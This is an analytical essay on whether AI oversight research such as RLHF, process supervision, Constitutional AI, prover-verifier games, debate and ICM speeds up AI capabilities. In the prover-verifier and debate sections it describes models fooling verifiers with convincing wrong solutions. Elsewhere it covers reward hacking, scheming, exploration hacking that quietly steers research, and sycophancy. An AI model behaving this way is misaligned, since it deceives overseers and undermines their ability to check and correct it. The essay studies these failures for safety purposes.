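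OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate responses that human reviewers rated highly, so both models learned from human feedback. The comparison therefore shows at most what reinforcement learning added. The two models may also have differed in their other training data.

Habryka's evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became known in February 2023 for hostile replies. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that the result was commercially unusable. If so, RLHF was valuable mainly for preventing bad answers, a benefit that average scores on ordinary tasks may not show. But his account of the training rested on another commenter's guess. A third participant noted that the chatbot repeated itself more than older models without RLHF had, which suggested that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

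### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano said he had never doubted that somebody would develop RLHF. He thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without any push from safety researchers. Habryka objected that Schulman was partly motivated by safety. He also said that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have set up its own RLHF system, and he discounted it because many of the same people had worked at OpenAI. DeepMind had in fact trained a chatbot, Sparrow, with RLHF by September 2022, but one of the researchers behind it, Irving, had moved there from OpenAI. So neither Anthropic nor DeepMind clearly developed the method independently of OpenAI's safety researchers.

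Another critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had no safety benefit either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters. This is a fair answer, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. If his work gave oversight research a year's head start, it may have given commercial developers one too. The benefit and the harm could still differ in size, because safety researchers could build on RLHF immediately, while companies had little use for it until their models improved.

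The AI safety company Conjecture criticised the argument more generally in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (February 2023). Conjecture points out that few people worked at the frontier of machine learning and that they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT, so useful ideas could go unnoticed for a long time. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason in steps. A small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about the technique for a few years before it became widely known, and developers then started training models to do it.

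Conjecture also argues that small gains made early have large effects later because progress is exponential. Whether this is right depends on the kind of gain. If capability doubles every year, a one-off improvement of 5% brings every later milestone forward by about 26 days, no matter when the improvement is made. The resulting difference in capability grows over time, but the time saved stays the same. If the work instead makes growth itself 5% faster, a milestone that was ten years away arrives almost six months early. A better training method is closer to a one-off gain, while a lasting rise in investment is closer to faster growth. Conjecture's argument is therefore stronger when applied to the investment and competition that Habryka focuses on than to the technical contribution of RLHF.

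Conjecture's remaining objection is that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher excuses their own. If 100 people each brought powerful AI forward by three days, the total would be about ten months. That total is probably too high for safety researchers, since Christiano guessed that he was already among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most. But the argument that safety research is a small part of progress is less reassuring at OpenAI than in the field as a whole, because around that time the company had about 30 researchers working mainly on alignment and about 100 working mainly on capabilities.

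Conjecture concludes that researchers should have overwhelming evidence before advancing capabilities for the sake of safety, because money and prestige already encourage them to find reasons to do so. This is a view about the burden of proof, not an estimate of how much RLHF sped up capabilities. The available estimates of that speed-up range from days to a few months.

### Marking each step of a solution

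*Process supervision* judges every step of a solution, so that bad reasoning does not earn full credit for reaching the right answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues tested it in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. They then trained a grader to predict these labels.

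The grader's score for a solution is the probability that every step is correct, which it calculates by multiplying the probabilities for the individual steps. If a solution has ten steps and the grader gives each a 98% chance of being correct, the score is 0.82. If it gives one of them only a 10% chance, the score falls to 0.08. The individual probabilities also show which step is likely to be wrong.

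A model based on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and the grader picked the best. Its choice was correct on 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the results were:

| How the researchers chose a solution | Correct |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 61.3% |
| Grader trained on final answers | 63.8% |
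| Grader trained on individual steps | 72.9% |

The two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison using smaller models and the same solutions for both. The large grader, rather than people, labeled the solutions. Training on steps again worked better, regardless of the amount of data.

OpenAI presented process supervision as a gain for both safety and performance. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argues that the method rewards reasoning that people endorse and makes that reasoning easier to follow. Safer methods sometimes make models less capable, a loss known as an *alignment tax*. OpenAI said that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improved performance, at least in mathematics. The company hoped that this would encourage developers to adopt the method.

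The experiments tested only the part of this claim about performance. A reader pointed out in a comment on a forum copy of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* that the results are about improving capabilities and bear on safety only by analogy. Lightman and colleagues also did not use the grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they could not see whether that model would learn to write steps that only looked correct.

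Others were already working on the idea. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues, including Irving, compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school math problems and found similar accuracy on final answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute their different result mainly to their much larger set of step labels.

Later researchers soon found ways to do without human labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) traces this work. One method, Math-Shepherd, has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. The step looks sound if six of eight continuations succeed, and is probably a mistake if none do. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) later scaled up this kind of labelling, and its title mentions only capability. LeanPRM itself uses labels from Lean to train a grader for proofs in ordinary language.

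Even so, process supervision seems to have contributed less to capabilities than its early results suggested. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) says that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still rewards final outcomes, and that graders of individual steps often give noisy scores. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that a learned grader of steps can be exploited in ways that a checker of final answers can't. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made its large gains in mathematics without rewarding individual steps. Rewarding final outcomes was cheaper and worked well, so process supervision probably sped up capabilities only slightly.

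### Feedback from a model instead of people

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced some of the human judgments in RLHF with a model's. The company wrote a short list of principles, which it called a constitution. In the first stage of training, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers using these principles, then learned to imitate the rewrites. In the second, a model used the principles to choose the better of two answers. Training then continued as in RLHF, with these choices replacing all human labels for harmfulness. People still labelled answers for helpfulness.

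Anthropic gave four reasons for the work. It wanted to study how AI could help supervise other AI, train an assistant that explained its objections instead of evading questions, make the rules behind the assistant's behaviour easier to see, and change those rules without collecting new human labels each time. The last reason would appeal to any developer, whatever its views on safety, and an assistant that evades fewer questions is also a better product.

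Model graders have since become essential for training on tasks without an answer key. Rubrics also resemble a constitution, since both are written criteria that a model applies, but this does not show that rubric methods came from Constitutional AI or that they would have arrived later without it.

There is some reason to think the idea would have spread anyway. Christiano recalled that his team at OpenAI had discussed using a model's predictions of human judgments in place of new labels. Human labels are also slow and expensive, so every developer had a reason to look for a substitute once models could follow written instructions well. The earlier research may therefore have brought the method forward by only a short time, even though the method became very important. There seems to be no public estimate of how long.

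### Games between a prover and a verifier

OpenAI's Superalignment Games team worked on a different problem, whether people can follow a model's reasoning. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a GPT-4-type model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

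The team's remedy was a game between a *prover*, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, whose training had used about a thousandth of the computing power. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains with reinforcement learning in two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier believes. As the "sneaky" prover, it tries to write wrong ones that the verifier believes.

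The reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for that problem and role. If one solution scores 2 points above the average, for example, the rewards are:

| Solution | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 2 points above average | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong, 2 points above average | −2 | +2 |
| Right or wrong, at or below average | −1 | −1 |

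The sneaky prover finds the verifier's mistakes, and the next verifier learns from them. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. But a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow, and one a ten-thousandth of the prover's size made training unstable.

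By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as easily as the original model's, and the solutions were much more often correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from the model trained only for correctness. That model was still the most accurate. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's lower accuracy a *legibility tax*, and suggest avoiding it by having a second model rewrite the first one's reasoning for people.

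The game was therefore worse than ordinary RLVR for training a better problem-solver. It could still have helped capabilities indirectly, because it also produced a verifier that was hard to fool, which developers want in a grader. But the published version is far from a general grader, because it needs problems with known answers and the team tested it only on grade-school mathematics.

### Does the "universal verifier" come from this work?

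A year later, reports that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" led some readers to connect it with these games. The forum user proverestimator asked in *proverestimator's shortform* whether the verifier might resemble a form of debate that the user considered similar to OpenAI's games. The user added that this form of debate examines only doubtful claims, while OpenAI's verifier reportedly checks every step.

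The evidence for a link is only circumstantial. The timing fits, since The Information published its article 13 months after the paper, and both systems belong to the same company. But The Decoder's summary of the reporting does not mention the games. It describes a verifier that rates even creative writing, while Kirchner and colleagues needed an answer key for every problem. Three of the paper's six authors had left OpenAI by the time it appeared. OpenAI may well have trained some of its later graders against a prover meant to fool them, but there is no public evidence that it did. The link is a guess, so it is weak support for the claim that oversight research speeds up capabilities.

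### Four cases chosen in hindsight

In all four cases, researchers looked for a cheaper or more informative way to judge a model's work, and developers had commercial reasons to want the same thing. Researchers measured the benefit for oversight better in some cases than in others. Lightman and colleagues reported a gain in performance and argued that safety would follow. Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could check a model's solutions, and found that making them easier to check reduced accuracy somewhat. Because performance is easier to measure than safety, methods that help both may look more common than they are.

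The cases are also not independent. Jan Leike took over Christiano's team at OpenAI and co-wrote both *Let's Verify Step by Step* and the paper on prover-verifier games. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was the manager who persuaded Christiano to use real human feedback in his first experiment. A small group of people who moved between a few laboratories did much of this work, so these cases may be weak evidence about safety researchers who work elsewhere and have no connection to a product.

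These methods are also well known because they worked. Suppose safety researchers began 40 oversight projects and four improved capabilities. Someone who looked only at those four would conclude that oversight research always speeds up AI, although the true rate would be one in ten. Less successful work is easy to overlook. For example, Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Parrish and colleagues in which debate did not make human judges with limited time more accurate. It is hard to see how that result could have sped up capabilities.

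The record could also understate how much oversight research sped up capabilities, since laboratories don't always publish their training methods, and an oversight method may have helped a model without outsiders knowing. A fairer test, which nobody appears to have done, would follow every oversight project from a particular year, such as 2018, including those that failed.

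## Does building verifiers for oversight mainly speed up capabilities?

The argument that it does is that a verifier good enough to oversee difficult work is also good enough to train on, and laboratories have strong commercial reasons to use it that way. Suppose a safety group builds a grader that finds flaws in plans for AI experiments, so that people can decide which of an AI system's plans to trust. The system's developer can use the same grader as the reward in GRPO to train the system to write better plans. The safety group has then helped build a stronger system, whose plans may be harder to check.

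Safety researchers sometimes describe their goal in terms that fit this argument. Jan Leike's talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* considers fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether an agent's long series of actions harmed anyone. People can judge many of these tasks now, but Leike expects that to change. He asks how to fully elicit a model's ability at such tasks, a question that a team interested only in capabilities could also ask. He presents scalable oversight as one of two broad approaches.

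### Overseeing takes more accuracy than training

A verifier can be good enough for training but not for oversight. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of good work and 20% of bad work. In the notation used earlier for imperfect checkers, T − F is 0.70, so the expected reward rises at 70% of the rate that a perfect verifier would give. A developer could train with that grader. But if people used it to screen 1,000 pieces of work a day, 10 of which would do serious harm, it would let through about two of those 10 every day.

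If safety researchers reduce the false acceptance rate from 20% to 2%, T − F rises to 0.88, which strengthens the training signal by about a quarter. Over five days, the screen misses one harmful item instead of ten. On these figures, capabilities benefit most from the first rough grader, and later work to make it reliable mainly helps oversight.

The calculation assumes that the grader's error rates stay fixed while the policy trains. If the policy can learn to trigger those errors, a reliable grader also helps training a lot, as it did in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues.

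### Krueger's objection

In January 2023, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, questioned whether anyone should build the systems that scalable oversight is meant for. His post, *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, uses the common example of an "AI CEO", which would run a company and make decisions that people could not evaluate. Krueger thinks developers should not aim for such systems and should instead make AI do simpler things reliably, so that people can judge the results unaided or with conventional tools. From this point of view, he writes, scalable oversight looks mostly like capabilities research.

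Krueger still sees one use for it. A developer could have people review a system's safety both with and without AI assistance, and deploy it only if it passes both reviews. If each review missed 10% of dangerous systems and the mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would pass both. The mistakes would probably be correlated, so the real figure would be between 1% and 10%.

Krueger later added that speeding up capabilities worried him less than a "chicken-and-egg" problem. If people trust a system because an AI assistant helped to check it, they need a reason to trust the assistant, and the same applies to any earlier assistant that helped to check that one. He compares this to a proof by induction without a base case, since nobody has shown how to build the first safe assistant.

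The first assistant may not have to be safe in every respect. DeepSeek's experts marked proofs by hand, which let the company test its proof grader before relying on it. But a test like this covers only work that resembles the sample, and it can't rule out that a grader will behave badly once the stakes are high.

Debate is meant to avoid the problem by not assuming that either AI system is honest. Its supporters hope to design the game so that a dishonest debater loses, in which case training should teach honesty. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what this would require. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch assumes that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that matter. It also assumes that small changes in the probabilities fed into an argument do not greatly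 change its result. If the second assumption fails on some question, the protocol gives no answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Debate therefore replaces trust in an assistant with trust in human judgment and in the training process. This improves on a circular argument, but people still have to show that both can be trusted.

### If laboratories would build them anyway

One commenter on Krueger's post argued that safety researchers could leave this work to others. As models become more competent, the commenter wrote, capabilities researchers will have strong incentives to train them beyond human level, and their main task will be finding ways to do so. Safety researchers might work on supervision for specific matters of human value, such as people's wellbeing, but need not help with supervision in general.

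This prediction has held up well, since laboratories now train their own graders and buy many environments. But it also weakens the claim that oversight research speeds up capabilities. If laboratories were about to build a verifier anyway, safety researchers who build it may be wasting their time, but they can't be speeding up capabilities much.

Krueger is wary of the argument that someone else will do the work if safety researchers don't. He expects it to stop being true at tipping points, where one person's choice can affect what a whole field considers acceptable. He thinks these points differ between types of research. His warning matters most for verifiers without an obvious buyer. Many companies want a better grader for code, so little would change if one researcher refused to build it, but it might be years before another team worked on a grader for philosophical arguments.

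### Training only on what the world can score

Another commenter disagreed with Krueger about the source of the danger. The commenter thought the main risk comes from building larger and more capable models, because a model competent enough to run a company is dangerous whether or not anyone gives it that job. The commenter would prefer to stop developers from building such models. But if others keep making models more capable, the commenter argued, refusing to align them on complicated tasks would leave people with very capable systems that had learned only from "external feedback signals from the world".

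Those systems would be good at predicting and changing real-world measurements. Suppose a company trains an AI manager only on reported profit. The manager can raise its reward by running the business well or by hiding losses until after the reporting date. A verifier that could assess the manager's decisions might catch this, but the profit figure alone would not reveal it. The commenter expected catastrophic reward hacking or deception from systems trained this way, and thought that making models of a fixed size more useful could plausibly reduce the risk.

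Krueger replied that asking developers not to build larger models is compatible with asking them not to train models on complicated tasks, and that both requests are likely to succeed if people become worried enough about AI and coordinate well. He also thought that the training method matters, and that developers who avoided reinforcement learning and similar methods would probably not get agents for a long time. Ediz Ucar answered that other kinds of powerful systems would soon lead to agents, because somebody would build them. Krueger did not disagree, but pointed out that somebody else would then be building the agents.

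A third commenter noted that Krueger's own proposal would also advance capabilities. Krueger wants models to learn simple behaviour from fewer human judgments, because human labour is limited, and any developer would welcome such a method. The commenter concluded that safety researchers should accept some advance in capabilities as a downside of their work and plan for it. Krueger largely agreed, but wanted the norm to be doing less ambitious things properly.

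In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025), Jacob Pfau, of the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that developers now train models by default on tasks that have verifiers, use them on tasks that don't, and hope this works out. If he is right, declining to build a verifier for a task will not keep AI systems away from it. People will still use models that learned some of their skills elsewhere and were never trained to do that task correctly.

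Earlier experiments give Pfau's concern some support, since gains on checkable tasks carry over only partly. Pfau doesn't think a good score would be enough, and his team wants evidence that training has reached the honest behaviour that a method like debate rewards. A model might prevent this by *exploration hacking*, which means deliberately avoiding behaviour that training would reinforce. Even a model whose individual answers all look reasonable could steer a research project away from a particular direction over hundreds of questions. An ordinary product team has less reason to study these problems, so this part of oversight research probably does less to speed up capabilities.

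### Why a good reward signal might matter

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates the reasons for wanting good reward signals. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that the distinctions were important but weighed the reasons differently:

| What a bad reward might do | Shlegeris | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model bad aims that affect its behaviour elsewhere, such as scheming (pretending to be well behaved while pursuing other goals) | Raises the risk, but probably not overwhelmingly | Very uncertain, and the effect could be large |
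| Lead the model to do something catastrophic in order to score well | Unlikely to come as a surprise, because earlier models would have done milder versions | Less worried about this, but still somewhat worried |
| Make the model less useful than it could be | The most important reason for research on scalable oversight | Also a good reason, partly because a smaller model could then do the same work |

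If Shlegeris is right about the last row, the main safety benefit of a better verifier is also a capability gain. That gain improves safety only if people use the more useful model to reduce risk, such as by doing safety research. A laboratory could instead use it to build the next model.

Shah thinks a smaller base model is less likely to scheme than a larger one of equal competence. Better training could therefore have a more direct safety benefit if it lets a developer use a small model for work that would otherwise need a large one. A developer who instead applies the better training to the largest model available gets more capability without this reduction in risk.

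They also disagreed about monitoring. Shah hoped that debate would produce better monitors, which are models that check other models' behavior for dangerous actions. Shlegeris replied that dangerous actions are rare, so developers have to invent examples for training and therefore already know the right labels. Shah answered that some invented examples may be harmless, and debate could identify them and reduce false alarms. A general reasoner trained through debate might also avoid learning superficial features of the invented examples. Nobody in the exchange cited an experiment that would settle the matter.

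### The dispute over ICM

A 2025 argument about one Anthropic method shows how hard it can be to classify this research. Anthropic wanted a way to train models whose work people cannot reliably supervise, because training on human approval might teach them to say what people want to hear. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), uses no outside labels. Given 100 proposed solutions to math problems, for example, ICM searches for a set of right-or-wrong labels that do not logically contradict each other and that let the model easily predict each label from the others. The model then trains on those labels.

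Training with ICM matched training on correct labels at checking mathematics, answering questions about common misconceptions, and choosing helpful responses. Anthropic also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

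A critic in an online discussion of Anthropic's fellowship programme argued that this work was capabilities research because it creates a training signal for tasks without labels, which developers badly want. The critic also thought the tests were weak evidence about safety. A model that knows more can answer questions about misconceptions correctly without being more honest, and nearly all the prompts in the helpfulness test were innocuous. Coherence does not guarantee good values either, since many sets of values are internally consistent.

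Another participant defended ICM as safety research with an argument that has eight premises, and considered the first and last the weakest. "Good behaviour" here means being helpful, honest and harmless:

| Premise | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| 1. A model that learns good behaviour on easy tasks will most naturally extend it to hard ones | Unproven |
| 2. Training on easy tasks alone is not enough to achieve this | Plausible, since skills carry over only partly |
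| 3. Reliable labels for hard tasks cost too much | True at the scale of a training run, but not for a small audit |
| 4. Unreliable labels are affordable | True, and developers already use them |
| 5. Unreliable labels give most of the capability that reliable ones would | Depends on the kind of error |
| 6. Training on unreliable labels most naturally leads to reward hacking | Likely if the policy can trigger the errors |
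| 7. ICM gives most or all of the capability that reliable labels would | True in several tests, less so for mathematics and coding |
| 8. ICM finds the most natural way to extend what the model has learned | Doubtful |

According to premises 3 to 6, developers without ICM would train on cheap, unreliable labels and get a capable model that exploits the labels' mistakes. ICM would give them a similarly capable model that behaves well, according to premises 7, 8 and 1. If all of this is true, ICM changes the model's behaviour much more than its capabilities, because developers would have had most of the capability anyway.

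Premise 5 is therefore crucial to the speed-up question. The algebra for imperfect checkers suggests that a policy can still learn most of what reliable labels would teach it if the labels' errors are random. But if the errors follow a pattern, the policy may learn to exploit them and lose useful ability, as happened with the weaker grader in the medical experiment. Premises 5 and 6 are in tension because worse reward hacking means developers get less capability from unreliable labels, so a method like ICM would add more.

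Premise 3 is partly a matter of quantity. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* suggests imagining researchers who can label a few hard cases, but only slowly and at high cost. If each expert judgment cost $100, a million would cost $100 million, while an audit of 1,000 would cost $100,000. Developers could therefore test a method like ICM on hard tasks even if they couldn't afford to train on expert labels.

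The first two premises are also in some tension. If good behaviour extends naturally from easy tasks to hard ones, it isn't obvious why training on easy tasks wouldn't be enough. The defender may mean that easy tasks teach the right aims but not the necessary skills. Even so, a model that tells the truth and one that says what people believe usually give the same answers to easy questions, so easy examples can't be used to tell them apart.

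### Does coherence lead to the truth?

The best evidence on premise 8 comes from Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested several methods that use either no labels or labels only for easy tasks. Instead of ICM, they used a procedure that needs less compute, in which a model labels examples, sees its own labels, and labels the examples again. Earlier work had found that this procedure's labels were often about as accurate as ICM's.

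Most methods found whichever feature stood out most, even when the prompt clearly asked for something else. They tended to separate a set of political claims by political leaning instead of by truth. *Three Challenges and Two Hopes for Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) also lists human beliefs among the features that a method could mistake for truth. An overseer would find that mistake especially hard to notice, since the labels would agree with what people already think.

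The methods also had trouble with questions that have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, hoping the methods would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions. Many were at least as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. The procedure that stood in for ICM classified every politically liberal answer as correct.

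In a more realistic test, the methods had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Methods without labels did poorly even when half of the training examples were malicious, and often did worse when 1% or none were. Real monitors would face a similar imbalance because attacks are rare. Combining several predictors, or adding labels from easy tasks, sometimes helped, but no method did well on all three problems.

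These experiments used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and some of the datasets were artificial. ICM might do better with a stronger model, but the burden of proof is on its defenders. Its capability gains have been measured, while its main safety benefit depends on premises 1 and 8, which have little support. On present evidence, the critic has the better case about this particular method. A method that picks out political leaning instead of truth is also a poor way to improve capabilities, though a developer who tested it only on mathematics might not find out until it failed.

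### Three quantities

Whether a verifier does more for capabilities or for safety depends on how much it raises the pace of AI progress, how soon somebody else would have built it, and how much safety it adds. The first two combine into a simple formula:

time gained = increase in pace × head start

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a verifier raises the pace by 1% and that another team would have built it six months later. Each day of those six months then brings 1.01 days' worth of ordinary progress. Over about 182 days, this adds up to 1.8 days. After that, the other team's verifier would have raised the pace anyway, so the lead stops growing. Other assumptions give other results:

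| Increase in pace | Head start of 1 month | Head start of 6 months | Head start of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 days | 1.8 days | 7 days |
| 10% | 3 days | 18 days | 73 days |

The estimates for RLHF cover a similar range, from days to a few months. A 10% increase would be very large for one verifier. A participant in the ICM dispute guessed that the field invests about 30 times as much in capabilities as in safety. If a third of all safety work counted fully as capabilities work, it would add about 1.1% to the total capabilities effort. But some research matters far more than its share of investment, and a new source of training signal could be an example.

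The head start is just as uncertain. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, suggested that laboratories would find and use methods like debate without help if they improved capabilities, and would otherwise ignore them because the safety case was too weak. He later said he had been at least somewhat wrong. A researcher working on debate replied that capabilities researchers might not get debate working on their own, because it involves many small design decisions and expensive training with several models. If so, safety researchers' work on debate would be more valuable, but it would also give capabilities a longer head start.

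To compare the lost time with the safety gained, suppose that an extra year of preparation would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Losing 1.8 days would then raise the risk by about 0.01 points, and losing 18 days would raise it by about 0.1. To be worth building, the verifier would have to reduce the risk by more than it adds through lost time. The 2-point figure is also invented, and nobody knows the real one.

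The safety benefit may also end after six months if the other team's verifier is just as good for oversight. But if it scores ordinary work well and misses the rare failures that overseers care about most, the safety benefit could last much longer than the head start.

The formula leaves out the effect of AI doing AI research. If better models help to build their successors, a verifier's effect may grow during the head start. An increase in pace that begins at 1% and doubles every two months averages 2.3% over six months, which gives a lead of 4.3 days instead of 1.8. Each day also matters more when progress is fast. A lead of 1.8 days means about 0.3% more capability if capability doubles every year, but about 4% more if it doubles every month. However, AIs doing research might shorten the head start by inventing the verifier sooner.

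Money and competition could matter more than any of this. If a verifier leads to a very successful product, it might attract investment that keeps the pace of progress higher long after the six months are over. That was Habryka's main concern about ChatGPT. The formula also counts every day as equally valuable, but Christiano expected the most useful safety work to happen when systems are close to dangerous.

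Building a verifier that laboratories would soon build themselves probably speeds up capabilities by a few days. Even that would be too much if the verifier did nothing for safety that the laboratories' own version wouldn't. If no laboratory is likely to build one for years, both the speedup and the possible safety benefit are larger, and the decision depends much more on whether the verifier can detect failures that a capable model is trying to hide.

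## What should safety researchers build, publish or hold back?

Safety researchers can favour verifiers that help safety more than capabilities, keep a verifier out of training, withhold details of how it works, or avoid some subjects altogether. Governments and laboratories can also limit how soon a new model helps build its successor, which would change how much harm a useful verifier could do.

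### Verifiers for honesty and secure code

Some verifiers reward good conduct without teaching much new skill. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and bluffs on the rest. An honesty verifier could penalise confident answers to questions that the model usually gets wrong. Training might then teach the model to admit ignorance on the other 40, but it would still know only 60 answers. Customers would value the change, so the method has some commercial benefit, but it would not make the model much better at research.

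Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests training models to be honest in many situations, because an honest model would make other problems easier to find and fix. This is hard because an honesty verifier has to establish what the model believes. People can do this for simple facts, but on harder questions they may reward the model for agreeing with them.

A proof checker can verify stated security properties of code. For example, a developer might specify that only the sender and recipient can read a message. An AI system would then write the messaging program and a Lean proof that this always holds. If the checker accepts the proof, people don't have to trust the AI system on this point.

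Claude's proofs of millions of lines suggest that length is no longer the main obstacle. Stating the right property to prove may be harder. For example, if the property covers a message but not its backup copies, a program can pass verification while leaving every backup open to anyone. This work also carries risks, because a failed proof can reveal a flaw that an attacker could use, and practice at writing verified code makes a model a better programmer. Still, Redwood Research thinks that making AI extremely good at a narrow skill, such as proofs for formal safety work, might speed up that work without raising risks as much as general progress would.

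### Teaching models the skills that safety research needs

Researchers disagree more about verifiers for messy conceptual work, such as judging a research plan. In the Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue for making AI systems better at this kind of work. They consider a strategy in which people hand over nearly all safety work to AI systems, including aligning later systems and deciding how to manage risks. They would much prefer more time. But if people must hand over the work quickly, Greenblatt and Stastny think the safest choice is a system only slightly more capable than the work requires, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and are easier to oversee.

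Models may become excellent at AI research before they are good at anticipating safety problems or making decisions with little feedback. People would then have to wait for a more capable and more dangerous system before handing over that work. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want models to develop these weaker skills sooner. They suggest training on tasks that need similar judgment but are easy to score, such as forecasting, and testing which kinds of practice carry over to the weaker skills. They accept that some general acceleration of AI capabilities may be unavoidable.

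A critic replied in 2026 that poor judgment and unreliable work on questions without answer keys hold back AI research as a whole, including capabilities research. The critic also doubts that anyone can improve one narrow skill without improving others. Asking a model to think step by step, for example, looked like a small trick, but it helped lead to reasoning models. Faster progress would also leave less time for work that can't be rushed, such as campaigning for a pause.

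A made-up example shows what is at stake. Suppose dangerous systems are 12 months away, and a new grader speeds up safety research by 20%. Without the grader, safety researchers would complete 12 months of work. With it, the result depends on how much it also speeds up capabilities research:

| Speed-up in capabilities research | Months until dangerous systems | Safety research completed, in months at the old pace | Months lost to campaigns and negotiations |
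|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 | 14.4 | 0 |
| 5% | 11.4 | 13.7 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 9.2 | 11.1 | 2.8 |

Greenblatt and Stastny's plan works only if practice at forecasting also improves safety research. The same practice would probably also help a model plan capabilities research, which involves choosing among uncertain ideas too. Training directly on questions about AI risk might have a narrower effect, but it would require many expert judgments. The critic would reconsider if someone showed that a narrow skill could be improved without a method that also works elsewhere. Gains in mathematics carry over unevenly to other subjects, which suggests this may be possible but doesn't show how to do it for conceptual reasoning.

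The critic also points out that some defenders of these projects make two claims that conflict if conceptual reasoning matters for capabilities. They say that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve because laboratories neglect it, and that safety researchers can't speed up capabilities much because laboratories have already found all the easy improvements.

The critic's argument about trust is probably the most important. A model that is good at alignment research is of limited use if people can't trust its work, and current models still flatter and mislead users. The critic expects research skill to improve anyway as models become more capable, so trustworthiness is more likely to be lacking. Greenblatt and Stastny partly agree. They treat scheming as a separate problem, but think it would account for most of the remaining risk at a careful developer with months to spare. They also want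 models that faithfully pursue people's interests on work nobody can check. So both sides have reason to want verifiers for trustworthiness, and the case for verifiers that mainly teach research skill is weaker.

### What becomes possible once safety has a score

Nobody can measure trustworthiness as a whole, but many specific failures have benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used such benchmarks to let AI agents do alignment research. They studied ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents shared their results for up to 48 hours.

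Every failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − starting score) ÷ (perfect score − starting score)

A model that rises from 0.40 to 0.70 on a benchmark with a perfect score of 1 has closed half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which is zero if the model makes no progress on any one of them. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an arithmetic mean of 53% but a geometric mean of 0. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by neglecting the hardest benchmark.

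Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. On deception they averaged 85%, while methods from six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and each agent team's score was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

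The improvements also extended to benchmarks the agents were not working on. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the improvement did not generalise when the agents worked with only one benchmark.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Claude Sonnet 5 was optimizing for this score, so the result is weaker evidence than a hidden test would give.

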